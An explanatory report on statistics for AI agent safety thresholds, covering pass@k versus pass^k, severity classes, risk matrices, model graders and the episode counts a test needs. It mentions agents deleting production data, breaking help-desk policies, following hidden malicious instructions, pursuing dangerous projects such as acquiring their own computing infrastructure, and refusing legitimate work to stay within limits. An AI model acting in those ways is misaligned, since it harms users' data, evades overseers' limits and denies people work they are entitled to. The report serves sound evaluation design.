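Evaluators often run an agent several times on the same task and summarize the results in two easily confused ways. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For an agent that succeeds with probability p, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives it as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The measure pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is pᵏ if the attempts are independent.

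A safety threshold should use the measure that requires every run to be free of violations. Requiring only one success across several runs is enough when someone can check the attempts and keep the best, as with a mathematical proof. It is useless for showing that an agent is safe, because a clean second run does not restore a database that the first run deleted.

Scores can differ greatly depending on whether an agent must succeed in at least one run or in every run. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of tasks but all 20 times on only 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score for succeeding all 20 times, at 47.53%. *BARC-Bench* applied both measures to safety, with five runs on each of 110 tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was safe at least once on 51.8% of tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 46.4%. When all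 five runs had to be safe, their order reversed, with Gemini at 23.6% and DeepSeek at 9.1%. GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five runs on 72.7% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%. *BARC-Bench* deliberately kept only tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed, so its scores are not rates for ordinary office work.

Nor can anyone work out the all-runs score from the average violation rate alone. The two agents below both commit violations in 10% of runs:

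| Agent | Safe in all five runs | Safe in at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% safe on every task | 59% of tasks | 99.999% of tasks |
| Always safe on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% of tasks | 90% of tasks |

Real agents fall in between. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested whether repeated runs behave as independent trials with one success rate and found systematic departures. An engineer can therefore learn from the gap between the two scores. A wide gap means the violations are scattered, while a narrow one means the agent fails repeatedly on particular tasks, which the engineer can find and study.

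An all-runs score is less suitable as the threshold itself, because it leaves the violation rate uncertain. If an agent is safe in all five runs on 99% of tasks, each remaining task could have anywhere from one to five runs with a violation. The agent's violation rate is therefore between 0.2% and 1%, which for the coding agent means 2,000 to 10,000 violating episodes a year. The all-runs score does suit a customer who runs the same job repeatedly. At 1 violation in 10,000 episodes, a clean-up job that runs every night has about a 3.6% chance of at least one violation in a year, assuming independent nights.

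### When failed attempts leave progress behind

Some properties concern a long project that would be dangerous if the agent completed it, such as acquiring its own computing infrastructure. One success in many attempts is enough to cause harm. Evaluators may divide the project into milestones, start the agent just before each one and see whether it reaches it. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what evaluators can conclude about a whole campaign of attempts from a record without any successes.

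They consider a task with four milestones and ten failed attempts at each, a record that Gemini 1.0 models produced in a 2024 evaluation. The aim is to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. How many attempts the record covers depends on what a failure erases:

- If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record covers 169 attempts by an analytic bound, and 185 by a computer-assisted proof.
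- If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the same record covers only 10 attempts.

An attempt here means one try at one milestone. Under full reset, the figure is 166 complete trials, each running from the start until the first failure or the finish.

If all four milestones are equally hard, 40 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 8.8% at each. Under full reset, the agent needs four successes in a row, and any given four attempts all succeed with a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Such a run could end at any of B − 3 places in a series of B attempts, so the total chance stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, which don't have to be consecutive. At the same 8.8% success rate, the chance of getting them passes 1% at the eleventh attempt.

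The result depends on conditions that the test does not check. The agent must not be able to skip a milestone or find another route, and each try must count against the budget. Whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone must be no higher than in the test. Evaluators also have to assume that the states they prepared represent those an agent would reach on its own.

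Limiting the average success rate is not enough. Suppose an administrator's password lies in an open file in 9% of environments, and finding it lets an agent pass all four milestones. In tests that use a fresh environment for each attempt, the agent would pass each milestone 9% of the time. Multiplying the four rates puts the chance of completing the task at about 1 in 15,000, but the agent would complete it in its first four attempts in 9% of environments. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a two-milestone version of this problem to show why the condition must hold after every history.

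A coding agent that leaves scripts, notes or stolen credentials on a disk keeps some of its progress. A standard should use the stricter count for such an agent unless the company wipes the environment after each failure.

### Which unit suits which property

A limit is usually best set in the unit in which the harm occurs, with a statement of how much work each unit contains.

| Property | Unit for the limit | What the standard must also state |
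|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes nothing outside its task | Episode, tested per opportunity | Opportunities of each kind per episode |
| The agent sends no confidential data outside the company | Episode, because the violation lies in a sequence | Length of episodes and mix of tasks |
| The agent approves no payment above its limit | Payment request | Requests per year, and how many exceed the limit |
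| A monitoring agent never shuts down a healthy server | Hour, as for continuous SIL functions | Number of servers and alarms per hour |
| A nightly job leaves other records intact | All runs in a stated period | Number of runs, and what the agent remembers |
| The agent does not complete a dangerous project | Campaign of a stated number of attempts | Whether progress survives a failure |

A rate per action makes sense mainly when the actions are alike and each one could break the rule, as with payment requests. The coding agent's actions range from reading a comment to deleting a database, so the company should keep its limit of 1 in 10,000 episodes and have the laboratory test the agent on opportunities to break the rule. With two opportunities per episode, the agent may break the rule in no more than 1 in 20,000 of them. If a review of real episodes later finds four opportunities per episode,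 that rate has to fall to 1 in 40,000 to keep the same limit per episode.

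## How should violations of different severity be weighed?

The company's limit of 100 violations a year counts every forbidden deletion equally and is based on the assumption that 1 in 10 causes a serious loss of data. If an update made these deletions less frequent but more serious, the agent could stay within the limit while customers lost more data.

A standard can account for severity in three ways. It can combine all violations into one score that gives more weight to more serious ones, set a separate limit on violations for each severity class, or fail any system that commits even one violation in the most serious class. All three designs need a scale of severity.

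### Grading a violation

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, sorts mishaps into four severity categories. Khlaaf adapted these categories to general-purpose AI models, building on *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022), which analyzed OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. The table shortens the adapted definitions and adds examples for the coding agent.

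| Class | Adapted definition, shortened | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, or significant loss of a system or assets | A production database and all its backups are gone |
| Critical | Consequential error affecting many people, or considerable loss of assets | Hundreds of customers lose a day's records |
| Major | Consequential error affecting a few people, or moderate loss of assets | One customer loses a week's work |
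| Minor | Error without long-term harm, or negligible loss of assets | An engineer restores a file from backup in minutes |

The company's "serious losses" are those in the major class or above.

For data, these definitions depend on how much is lost and how many people lose it. They mention reversibility only for environmental damage, although it matters just as much for a database. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades agents' actions on a seven-level scale by whether they were reversible, reached other people or gave someone new access rights, but not by how much they destroyed. An irreversible deletion that affects only the current user gets the same middle grade whether the agent erased one scratch file or, as in Matt Shumer's case, almost everything on a computer. A scale for deletions needs to account for both the extent of the loss and whether it can be reversed.

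Who is affected also matters. Khlaaf and colleagues considered whether a harm would fall mainly on one group. A fourth criterion is whether anyone can intervene in time. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) assess this in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* by asking how autonomously the agent was acting and whether someone could detect the failure before it did harm, though they call their ratings illustrative. For example, if an agent moves files to a recycling bin that keeps them for 30 days, someone has plenty of time to intervene.

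The actual damage from a violation depends partly on luck, so its severity grade should reflect the harm it would plausibly have caused, given the safeguards that count under the standard.

### One score or separate ceilings?

Suppose the company divides its harm budget into four limits, each a tenth of the one before. Per million episodes, it tolerates 100 violations of any kind, 10 that are major or worse, 1 that is critical or worse, and 0.1 that are catastrophic, or one in ten years. (Aviation lowers its limits by a factor of 100 per class.) The company also considers using a weighted score instead, with a limit of 100 points. It then tests two versions of the agent on a million episodes each.

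| Class | Points per violation | Current version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 80 | 40 |
| Major | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Critical | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted score** | | **92** | **50** |

The updated version destroyed a production database and all its backups, yet it passes with a much better score because it made half as many minor mistakes. With separate ceilings, the current version is within all four limits. The updated version is within the first three, with 44 violations in total, 4 major or worse and 1 critical or worse, but it fails the fourth because one catastrophic violation in a million episodes is ten times the ceiling.

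The weights are part of the problem, because four avoided scratch-file deletions can offset one destroyed database. If the points rose tenfold with each severity class, the updated version would score 1,070 and the current one 140. But even when the weights match the actual harm, enough small improvements can offset a catastrophe.

Separate ceilings can also produce poor results. An agent with only 105 minor violations exceeds the first ceiling and fails. An agent with 90 minor, 9 major and 1 critical violation passes all four, even though it scores 280 to the first agent's 105 when each severity level is weighted ten times as heavily as the one below. A sensible compromise is to use the ceilings to determine which agents pass and to publish a severity-weighted score so that buyers can compare those that pass.

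Owiredu-Ashley found a case in which the violation rate fell but severity rose. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in an agent's material, a defense lowered the share of successful attacks on GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%, but the number of episodes at the two most severe levels rose from one to three. With about 50 episodes in each condition, the increase could easily be chance, but the success rate alone would not have shown it at all. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) avoids this problem by reporting the share of runs graded 3 or higher on a severity scale from 0 to 5 as its main result and average severity only as a secondary one.

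### Compliance and harm in the Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, combine their separate scores for compliance and severity into a single safety score:

compliance = share of tasks without a violation

harm score = 1 − average weight of the worst violation in each violating task

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

A low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. All three scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Because the harm score covers only violating tasks, an agent cannot improve it by completing more tasks without violations.

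One study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. On τ-bench, a simulated airline help desk, the rules required agents to avoid unauthorized changes, charge and refund the correct amounts, check customers' identities, and keep to policy when users tried to talk them out of it. The newest frontier models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. Severe violations were rare but still occurred.

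Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the 13 agents on Princeton University's results page for the help-desk test, *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, have harm scores between 0.25 and 0.50. The average weight was therefore between 0.5 and 0.75, the level of a medium violation or worse.

The page also shows how a combined score can conceal severity. One agent has a compliance of 0.99 and a harm score of 0.50. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 0.50, or 0.995, which the page rounds to 1.00. The test has 26 tasks with five runs each, so a compliance of 0.99 corresponds to one violating run in 130. If that violation had been of the highest severity, the agent would still have scored 0.99. An agent with ten low-severity violations would have scored 0.98 and ranked below it.

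Rabanser and colleagues treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint, separate from their overall reliability score. But within the safety score, fewer minor violations can offset a catastrophic one. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) comes closer to separate ceilings by recommending that evaluators report worst cases and the distribution of severity as well as averages. Princeton's *Key Findings* recommends minimum safety thresholds before deployment but proposes no values.

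### Risk matrices and multiplied ranks

Many organizations combine severity and frequency in a risk matrix, a table that assigns each combination a priority such as "low" or "high". MIL-STD-882E includes one, which Khlaaf adapts. In Khlaaf's example, biased output from a language model is "critical" (category 2) and "occasional" (level C), which gives it the index 2C.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that such tables can mislead. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. A matrix can also give very different risks the same rating, which Cox calls range compression. Khlaaf's "occasional" level, for example, runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. If these rates were per episode, the level would cover from 1,000 to 100,000 violations a year by the coding agent. Two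 people can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because the categories leave room for judgment.

Risk matrices are least accurate when more severe events are rarer, and can then be worse than guessing. Suppose severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 is "high", and risk is the product of the two. A hazard with severity 0.8 and frequency 0.1 has a risk of 0.08, but it falls in the "medium" cell because one of its values is high. A hazard with 0.45 on both scales has a risk of about 0.20, but it falls in the "low" cell. A good AI standard creates this pattern because it tries to make grave violations rare.

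Multiplying ranks adds another error. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers often rate severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply them into a risk priority number. A fatal failure rated 10, 2 and 2 gets 40, less than the 50 for a nuisance rated 2, 5 and 5. The ranks only give an order, and a severity of 10 is not necessarily five times as bad as a severity of 2, so the product has no fixed meaning. Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells risk-management software, finds the same mistake in British aviation guidance and compares it to calling 70 degrees twice as hot as 35. The points from 1 to 4 in the coding agent's score have the same defect.

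The case for keeping coarse classes is that people often have no better data. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's criticism on 12 infections spread by blood transfusions. The more severe infections were indeed rarer, and risks in the "low" cells differed by a factor of 1,000. But a wrong ranking between cells appeared only when Vatanpour and colleagues added hypothetical infections based on the trend in the data. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

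Coarse classes also suit human judgment. *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) points out that the categories in MIL-STD-882E are logarithmic, with each step multiplying the size of the loss, which matches the differences people can perceive. Most people can tell that losing a company is worse than losing a draft, but few could say whether losing one database is 20% worse than losing another. In *CAPSafe* (2026), a test of robots' safety reasoning, human raters agreed with the order of the severity classes in 28 of 30 pairs of hazards, even though two language models had assigned the grades.

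Setting a separate ceiling on the frequency of violations in each severity class keeps the useful part of a risk matrix and avoids most of its errors. The grader only has to choose a severity class, the laboratory measures frequency as a number, and nobody multiplies a severity rank by a frequency rank.

### When a model assigns the grade

Reading a million episodes is too much work for people, so laboratories often have a language model grade severity. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o and list this reliance on a model among their study's limitations. They instructed GPT-4o to rate each error from 0 to 10, with 6 to 8 meaning "high" severity, such as exposed personal data. But they then counted scores in that range as medium, which halved their weight.

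Models tend to be better at ranking violations by severity than at placing them on a fixed scale. In *FUSE* (2026), a model and three experts in chemical and biological safety scored the same 50 agent transcripts. The model ranked them in broadly the same order as the experts but scored them 23.8 points safer on average, and the gap was widest for the most unsafe transcripts. A standard with separate ceilings for different severity levels depends on how those transcripts are graded.

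High agreement can also be misleading when most cases are easy or fall into the same class. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model and human annotators agreed in 78% to 87% of cases on whether a counseling response was harmful. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, on a measure that corrects for chance agreement and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect. Models can also make the same mistakes as each other. Owiredu-Ashley's three model judges agreed closely with each other and with a rule-based program, but all three missed every case in which an agent's harmful actions escalated from step to step.

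For the most severe violations, a standard can rely less on a model's judgment by listing events that a program can detect, such as the deletion of a production database. People can then review every episode that the program or the model rates near the top of the severity scale, since there should be few enough to read.

### Zero observed violations and a zero rate

Some designs treat the most severe violations as automatic failures. *POLAR* (2026), a system that screens agents' tool calls, scores a sequence of actions by its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step reduces the whole score to zero. A standard can apply the same rule across a test by failing any agent that commits a catastrophic violation.

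"Zero tolerance" can mean that the test found no violations or that the agent's true violation rate is zero. A laboratory can verify that a test produced no catastrophic violations, but it cannot show from any sample that the true rate is zero. Even a million episodes without a catastrophic violation would give an upper confidence bound of about 3 per million, which is 30 times the company's ceiling for such violations.

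A zero-tolerance rule therefore means little unless the standard also states the number of episodes. The rule also becomes harder to pass as that number grows. An agent that exactly meets the ceiling of one catastrophe in 10 million episodes has a 10% chance of failing a test of 1 million episodes and a 63% chance of failing a test of 10 million. A developer who could choose the number of episodes would have a reason to run fewer, so the standard should fix the number in advance.

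Despite these limits, the rule is reasonable for the most serious violations. When the tolerable rate is far below what the test can measure, a single violation is strong evidence of a problem, and engineers can study it to find the cause. Developers should not be able to dismiss it as bad luck and run the test again. A company that wants an actual rate of zero has to make the violation impossible, for example by keeping backups where the agent has no permission to delete them. Its claim to a zero rate then depends on whether those permissions work.

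### A floor on usefulness

An agent that refuses every task never deletes anything, so it would stay within every ceiling. On Owiredu-Ashley's scale, a refusal gets the best grade. The stricter the ceiling, the more a developer gains by making the agent refuse borderline work.

An incompetent agent can also look safe. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 356 tasks with real tools such as a browser and a file system. In 35% to 49% of the tasks, the agent failed before it could do harm, for example because it couldn't log in to a website. A program that checked only the final state of the files and databases recorded these failures as safe.

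A comparison between two models can reverse when their unsafe rates include tasks they failed before reaching the risky point. Among the tasks in which it reached that point, GPT-5 behaved unsafely in 53% and DeepSeek-R1 in 63%. But DeepSeek-R1 failed before that point in 49% of tasks, compared with 35% for GPT-5. As a share of all tasks, DeepSeek-R1 was therefore unsafe in about 32% and GPT-5 in 34%, which makes DeepSeek-R1 look slightly safer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues avoid this by excluding the early failures from their unsafe rates. They also report how often each agent handled a task correctly, which was 40% for GPT-5 and 21% for DeepSeek-R1.

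A standard can prevent this by pairing its ceilings with a usefulness floor, the minimum share of tasks an agent must complete correctly and without a violation. The company might require 80% on ordinary coding tasks. The grader should count a refusal or a question to the user as correct only where a careful engineer would also have stopped. Vijayvargiya and colleagues similarly count an outright refusal as success when refusing is the right response. The laboratory should measure the floor and the ceilings in the same episodes, so that a developer cannot submit a cautious configuration for the ceilings and a capable one for the floor.

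A safety standard should cover usefulness rather than leave it to customers. Customers will reject an agent that refuses everything, but they are less likely to reject one that refuses a fifth of its work. They may instead switch off its safeguards or give it wider permissions to get the work done, and the certified result would no longer describe the agent they run. Stopping can also be dangerous, as when an agent abandons a database migration halfway through.

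## How many test episodes does a threshold require?

A laboratory needs about 30,000 episodes to show that the coding agent meets the company's limit of 100 violations per million. It needs about 30 million episodes to show that the agent meets the ceiling on catastrophic violations, which is as much work as the company gives the agent in thirty years.

### The zero-violation rule

An agent with violation rate p completes one episode cleanly with probability 1 − p, and n independent episodes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If a laboratory passes only agents with a completely clean test, it can hold the chance of passing an agent with this rate to 5% by choosing n so that:

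(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms turns this into n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n is roughly 3 ÷ p. At 99% confidence, n is roughly 4.6 ÷ p. An agent with a higher rate is even less likely to finish cleanly, so the same n is enough for every agent over the limit.

| Tolerable rate per episode | Clean episodes for 95% confidence | Clean episodes for 99% confidence |
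|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

The company's limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires 29,956 clean episodes. If each episode takes 30 minutes, 100 copies of the agent would finish in just over six days. At $1 per episode, the test would cost about $30,000. The equivalent test for critical violations, which have a ceiling of 1 in a million, would cost about $3 million.

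Testing by opportunity instead of by episode can save time. With two opportunities per episode, the limit is 1 in 20,000 opportunities, and testing it requires 59,914 clean opportunities. That takes about 30,000 episodes of ordinary work, but only about 6,000 if the laboratory builds episodes with ten opportunities each. The smaller figure holds only if the agent's behavior at one opportunity does not depend on what happened at the others.

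### Permitting a few violations

Under the zero-violation rule, one violation fails the agent, even if it comes in the last of 29,956 episodes. A standard can permit a few violations if the laboratory runs more episodes. The usual tool for this is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For k violations in n episodes, the 95% upper bound is the violation rate at which an agent would have exactly a 5% chance of committing k or fewer violations. When k is zero, this is the same as the zero-violation rule.

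*CORE-RL* uses this bound because common approximations based on the normal distribution are unreliable when the failure rate is close to zero. The simplest of them, the Wald interval, gives an upper bound of 0% after any test with no failures, even a test of ten episodes.

For a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the requirements are:

| Violations permitted | Episodes required | Highest observed rate that passes |
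|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 0 |
| 1 | 47,437 | 1 in 47,437 |
| 2 | 62,956 | 1 in 31,478 |
| 3 | 77,535 | 1 in 25,845 |
| 5 | 105,128 | 1 in 21,026 |
| 10 | 169,619 | 1 in 16,962 |

The observed rate always has to be well below the limit, and the gap narrows as the test grows.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, proves a similar guarantee for its pass verdict with a two-sided interval, which splits the permitted error between overestimating and underestimating the rate. For the coding agent, a two-sided 95% interval would raise the requirement from 29,956 clean episodes to 36,887. A standard that requires "95% confidence" therefore has to state whether the bound is one-sided.

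### Passing an unsafe agent and failing a safe one

The 5% caps only the consumer's risk, which is the chance of passing an unsafe agent. A test can also fail an agent that meets the limit. The chance of this, called the producer's risk, is surprisingly large when the standard permits no violations during the test.

| True rate | Violations per million episodes | Chance of passing: 0 in 29,956 | Chance of passing: up to 3 in 77,535 | Chance of passing: up to 10 in 169,619 |
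|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 74% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 55% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 50 | 22% | 46% | 77% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 200 | 0.25% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

In all three tests, the chance of passing falls from 100% for an agent that never commits a violation to 5% for an agent whose true violation rate is at the limit. In the zero-violation test, it drops steeply from the start, so an agent with a tenth of the limit's violation rate still fails about one time in four. In the larger tests, it stays near 100% for longer and then falls more sharply. A test of unlimited size would pass every agent below the limit and none above it.

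A standard can set the number of episodes and the permitted number of violations together by fixing two points on the curve. Suppose the committee wants an agent at the limiting violation rate to pass at most 5% of the time, and an agent at a fifth of the limiting rate to pass at least 90% of the time. The smallest test that meets both requirements has 77,535 episodes and permits three violations. If the committee wants agents at half the limiting rate to pass at least 90% of the time too, the test needs about 255,000 episodes and must permit 17 violations.

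Developers would have to either run more episodes or make their agents safer than the limit requires. To have a good chance of passing the zero-violation test, a developer has to build an agent whose violation rate is far below the limit. The committee may want that for serious violations. For minor ones, the test can keep useful agents off the market through bad luck alone.

### Extending a test or trying again

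The stated confidence holds only if the laboratory fixes the test in advance. Extending a failed test gives an unsafe agent extra chances to pass, just as repeating the test does. Suppose the laboratory starts with the zero-violation test, then extends it to 47,437 episodes after one violation, to 62,956 after two and to 77,535 after three. Each number is correct for a test planned at that size, but together they give the agent four chances to pass, and an agent whose violation rate is exactly at the limit passes about 11% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that a rule chosen after seeing the results needs its own calculation of error. They define a valid evaluator as one that limits the chance of ever passing an unsafe agent, no matter when the evaluator decides to stop.

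A standard can allow extensions if it divides the 5% between the initial test and the extensions beforehand. For example, it could allot 2.5% to passing an agent after 36,887 clean episodes. If the agent commits exactly one violation in those episodes, the laboratory continues to about 50,000 in total and passes the agent if it commits no more violations, which uses the remaining 2.5%. Stopping early to fail an agent doesn't require dividing the 5%. If the standard permits three violations, the laboratory can stop at the fourth, and an agent that violates the rule once in 1,000 episodes will usually reach that point within several thousand episodes.

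Developers normally repair an agent before they resubmit it. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) studies this situation for nuclear reactor shutdown software. The operator wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software failed on at most 1 demand in 1,000, which takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. If the software failed, engineers had to find and remove the fault. The obvious next step was to repeat the test and ignore the old results, which seems cautious because the software gets no credit for its earlier successes.

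Littlewood and Wright showed that restarting the test after a failure can be too lenient, because it also ignores the failure. Under their rule, the software needs 6,635 demands in total if it has failed once and 8,402 if it has failed twice. If it fails on demand 1,000, the repaired software must handle another 5,635 demands without failing, which is more than the original test required. If the failure comes on the last demand of the original test, only 2,033 more are needed.

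Littlewood and Wright's rule assumes that a repair does not make the software worse, though they acknowledge that a bad repair could do unlimited damage. The assumption is weaker for an AI agent, because retraining can change its behavior on tasks unrelated to the violation. After retraining, it is therefore prudent to require either a complete new test or the episodes remaining under the rule, whichever is greater. If the coding agent fails at episode 5,000, the new version would need the remaining 42,437 clean episodes. If it fails at episode 25,000, the new version would need the 29,956 clean episodes of a complete new test.

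### What current safety benchmarks can show

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared eight AI safety test suites with these requirements. The suites have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. A model that gives harmful answers 1 time in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 95%. Kaur calls this probability false certification. Reducing it to 5% at a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight suites contains.

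But small tests are adequate for common failures. A harm rate of 1 in 100 requires only 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. A clean run of AdvBench supports the claim that the harm rate on similar prompts is at most 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Kaur recommends publishing this bound instead of stating that no harmful outputs occurred.

Comparing two systems takes much more testing than checking one against a limit. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a harm rate of 1 in 100. By the same formula, the coding agent's developer would need about 371,000 episodes per version to detect an improvement from 1 violation in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. It is therefore hard to support a claim that a new version is twice as safe when violations are rare.

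Kaur also measures how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The method compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p or that it is half of p. After n clean trials, the odds in favor of the higher rate change by this factor:

[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A run of 520 prompts with no failures is 0.77 times as likely if the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 as if it is 1 in 2,000. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would still give the higher one a 43% chance afterward. The coding agent's 29,956 clean episodes are stronger evidence for the lower of two rates, since that result is only 0.22 times as likely at 1 in 10,000 as at 1 in 20,000.

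The factor gets closer to 1 as p falls, so for any number of trials there is a rate below which a clean test reduces the odds by less than half. Kaur estimates that this floor is about 1.4 in 100,000 for 100,000 independent trials. The company's limit on all violations is well above the floor, but its limits on critical and catastrophic violations are below it. Running a million trials would lower the floor tenfold.

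The required change in the odds can also be based on the harm each kind of mistake would do. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds, a clean test has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, Kaur's formula then requires 92,097 clean trials, about three times as many as the 95% rule. This calculation gives a reason for requiring that much evidence, whereas 95% is mostly a convention.

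### Many runs of a few scenarios

All these numbers assume independent episodes. *CORE-RL* tries to ensure this by resetting the simulator and drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances for each episode. A laboratory that writes 300 coding scenarios and runs each one 100 times also has 30,000 episodes, but they are much less informative than 30,000 different tasks. If the agent either always or never violates the rule in a given scenario, the 29,700 repeat runs add no information. A test with no violations then shows only that the agent fails in at most about 1% of scenarios.

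Real agents usually fall between this extreme and full independence. Statisticians describe the similarity of runs within a scenario with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent runs and 1 for identical ones. With m runs per scenario, the effective number of episodes is approximately:

effective episodes = actual episodes ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With a correlation of only 0.1, the laboratory's 30,000 episodes provide about as much information as 2,750 independent ones. Kaur warns that this formula is a rough guide and that the effective number should not be used in the Clopper–Pearson calculation, which needs a count of independent trials. A better method is the beta-binomial model, in which the violation rate varies from scenario to scenario. Under that model, with the same correlation, an agent at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would complete all 30,000 episodes without a violation about 50%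 of the time, compared with 5% if the episodes were independent. To bring the chance down to 5% while running each scenario 100 times, the laboratory would need about 1,300 scenarios and 130,000 episodes.

To prove a low rate, then, it is best to run as many different scenarios as possible, once each. Writing tens of thousands of realistic scenarios may cost more than running them. If a language model generates them from a few templates, the results cluster again, because scenarios from the same template tend to have the same outcome.

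Developers' reports often leave out the information needed to judge this. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not give the number of harmful responses. A reader can estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts produce harmful results, but not how often a user would receive a harmful response.

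Attacks by human experts have to be counted differently. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred probes and adapts each one to the previous answer has run one trial, because the probes depend on one another. A second trial begins when someone starts over without any information from the first.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Suppose the grader wrongly reports a violation in 0.1% of clean episodes. Over 29,956 episodes, an agent at the limit of 1 in 10,000 commits about 3 real violations, while the grader adds about 30 false ones, so the agent appears to have 11 times its true violation rate. Even an agent that never commits a violation would have almost no chance of finishing the test with none reported.

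Having people check every reported violation is better than subtracting the expected 30 false alarms. The number of false alarms varies by chance by five or six in either direction, which is more than the 3 violations the laboratory is looking for. Checking about 33 reports takes little time and makes a grader with a 0.1% false-alarm rate usable.

Violations the grader misses are harder to deal with, because nobody reviews an episode the grader marks clean. If the grader catches a random 90% of violations, the laboratory can compensate by raising the number of clean episodes from 29,956 to 33,285. If it catches half, the number doubles. More episodes don't help if the grader always misses one kind of violation. A laboratory can measure the miss rate by planting violations in recorded episodes. If the grader catches all 299 planted violations of one kind, the laboratory can use the zero-violation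 rule to conclude with 95% confidence that the grader misses at most 1 in 100 of that kind.

Language models are still far from accurate enough to grade these tests. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) calculates Clopper–Pearson bounds for agents that choose between software tools, using a grader that combines fixed rules with a language model. The grader agreed with human judgment on 93.0% of 200 audited outcomes, and correcting its mistakes moved the bounds by up to 5 percentage points. A shift that large is tolerable for an agent that often fails, but it is 500 times the coding agent's limit of 0.01%.

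### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test aircraft software to the standard that aviation expects. If the software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is 10 billion hours. Engineers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

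They also examined two ways of avoiding the wait. One is to repair faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they cite, six repairs reduced a program's failure probability from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, engineers would reach the required level after removing 23 faults, but the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In tests of a military-style command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

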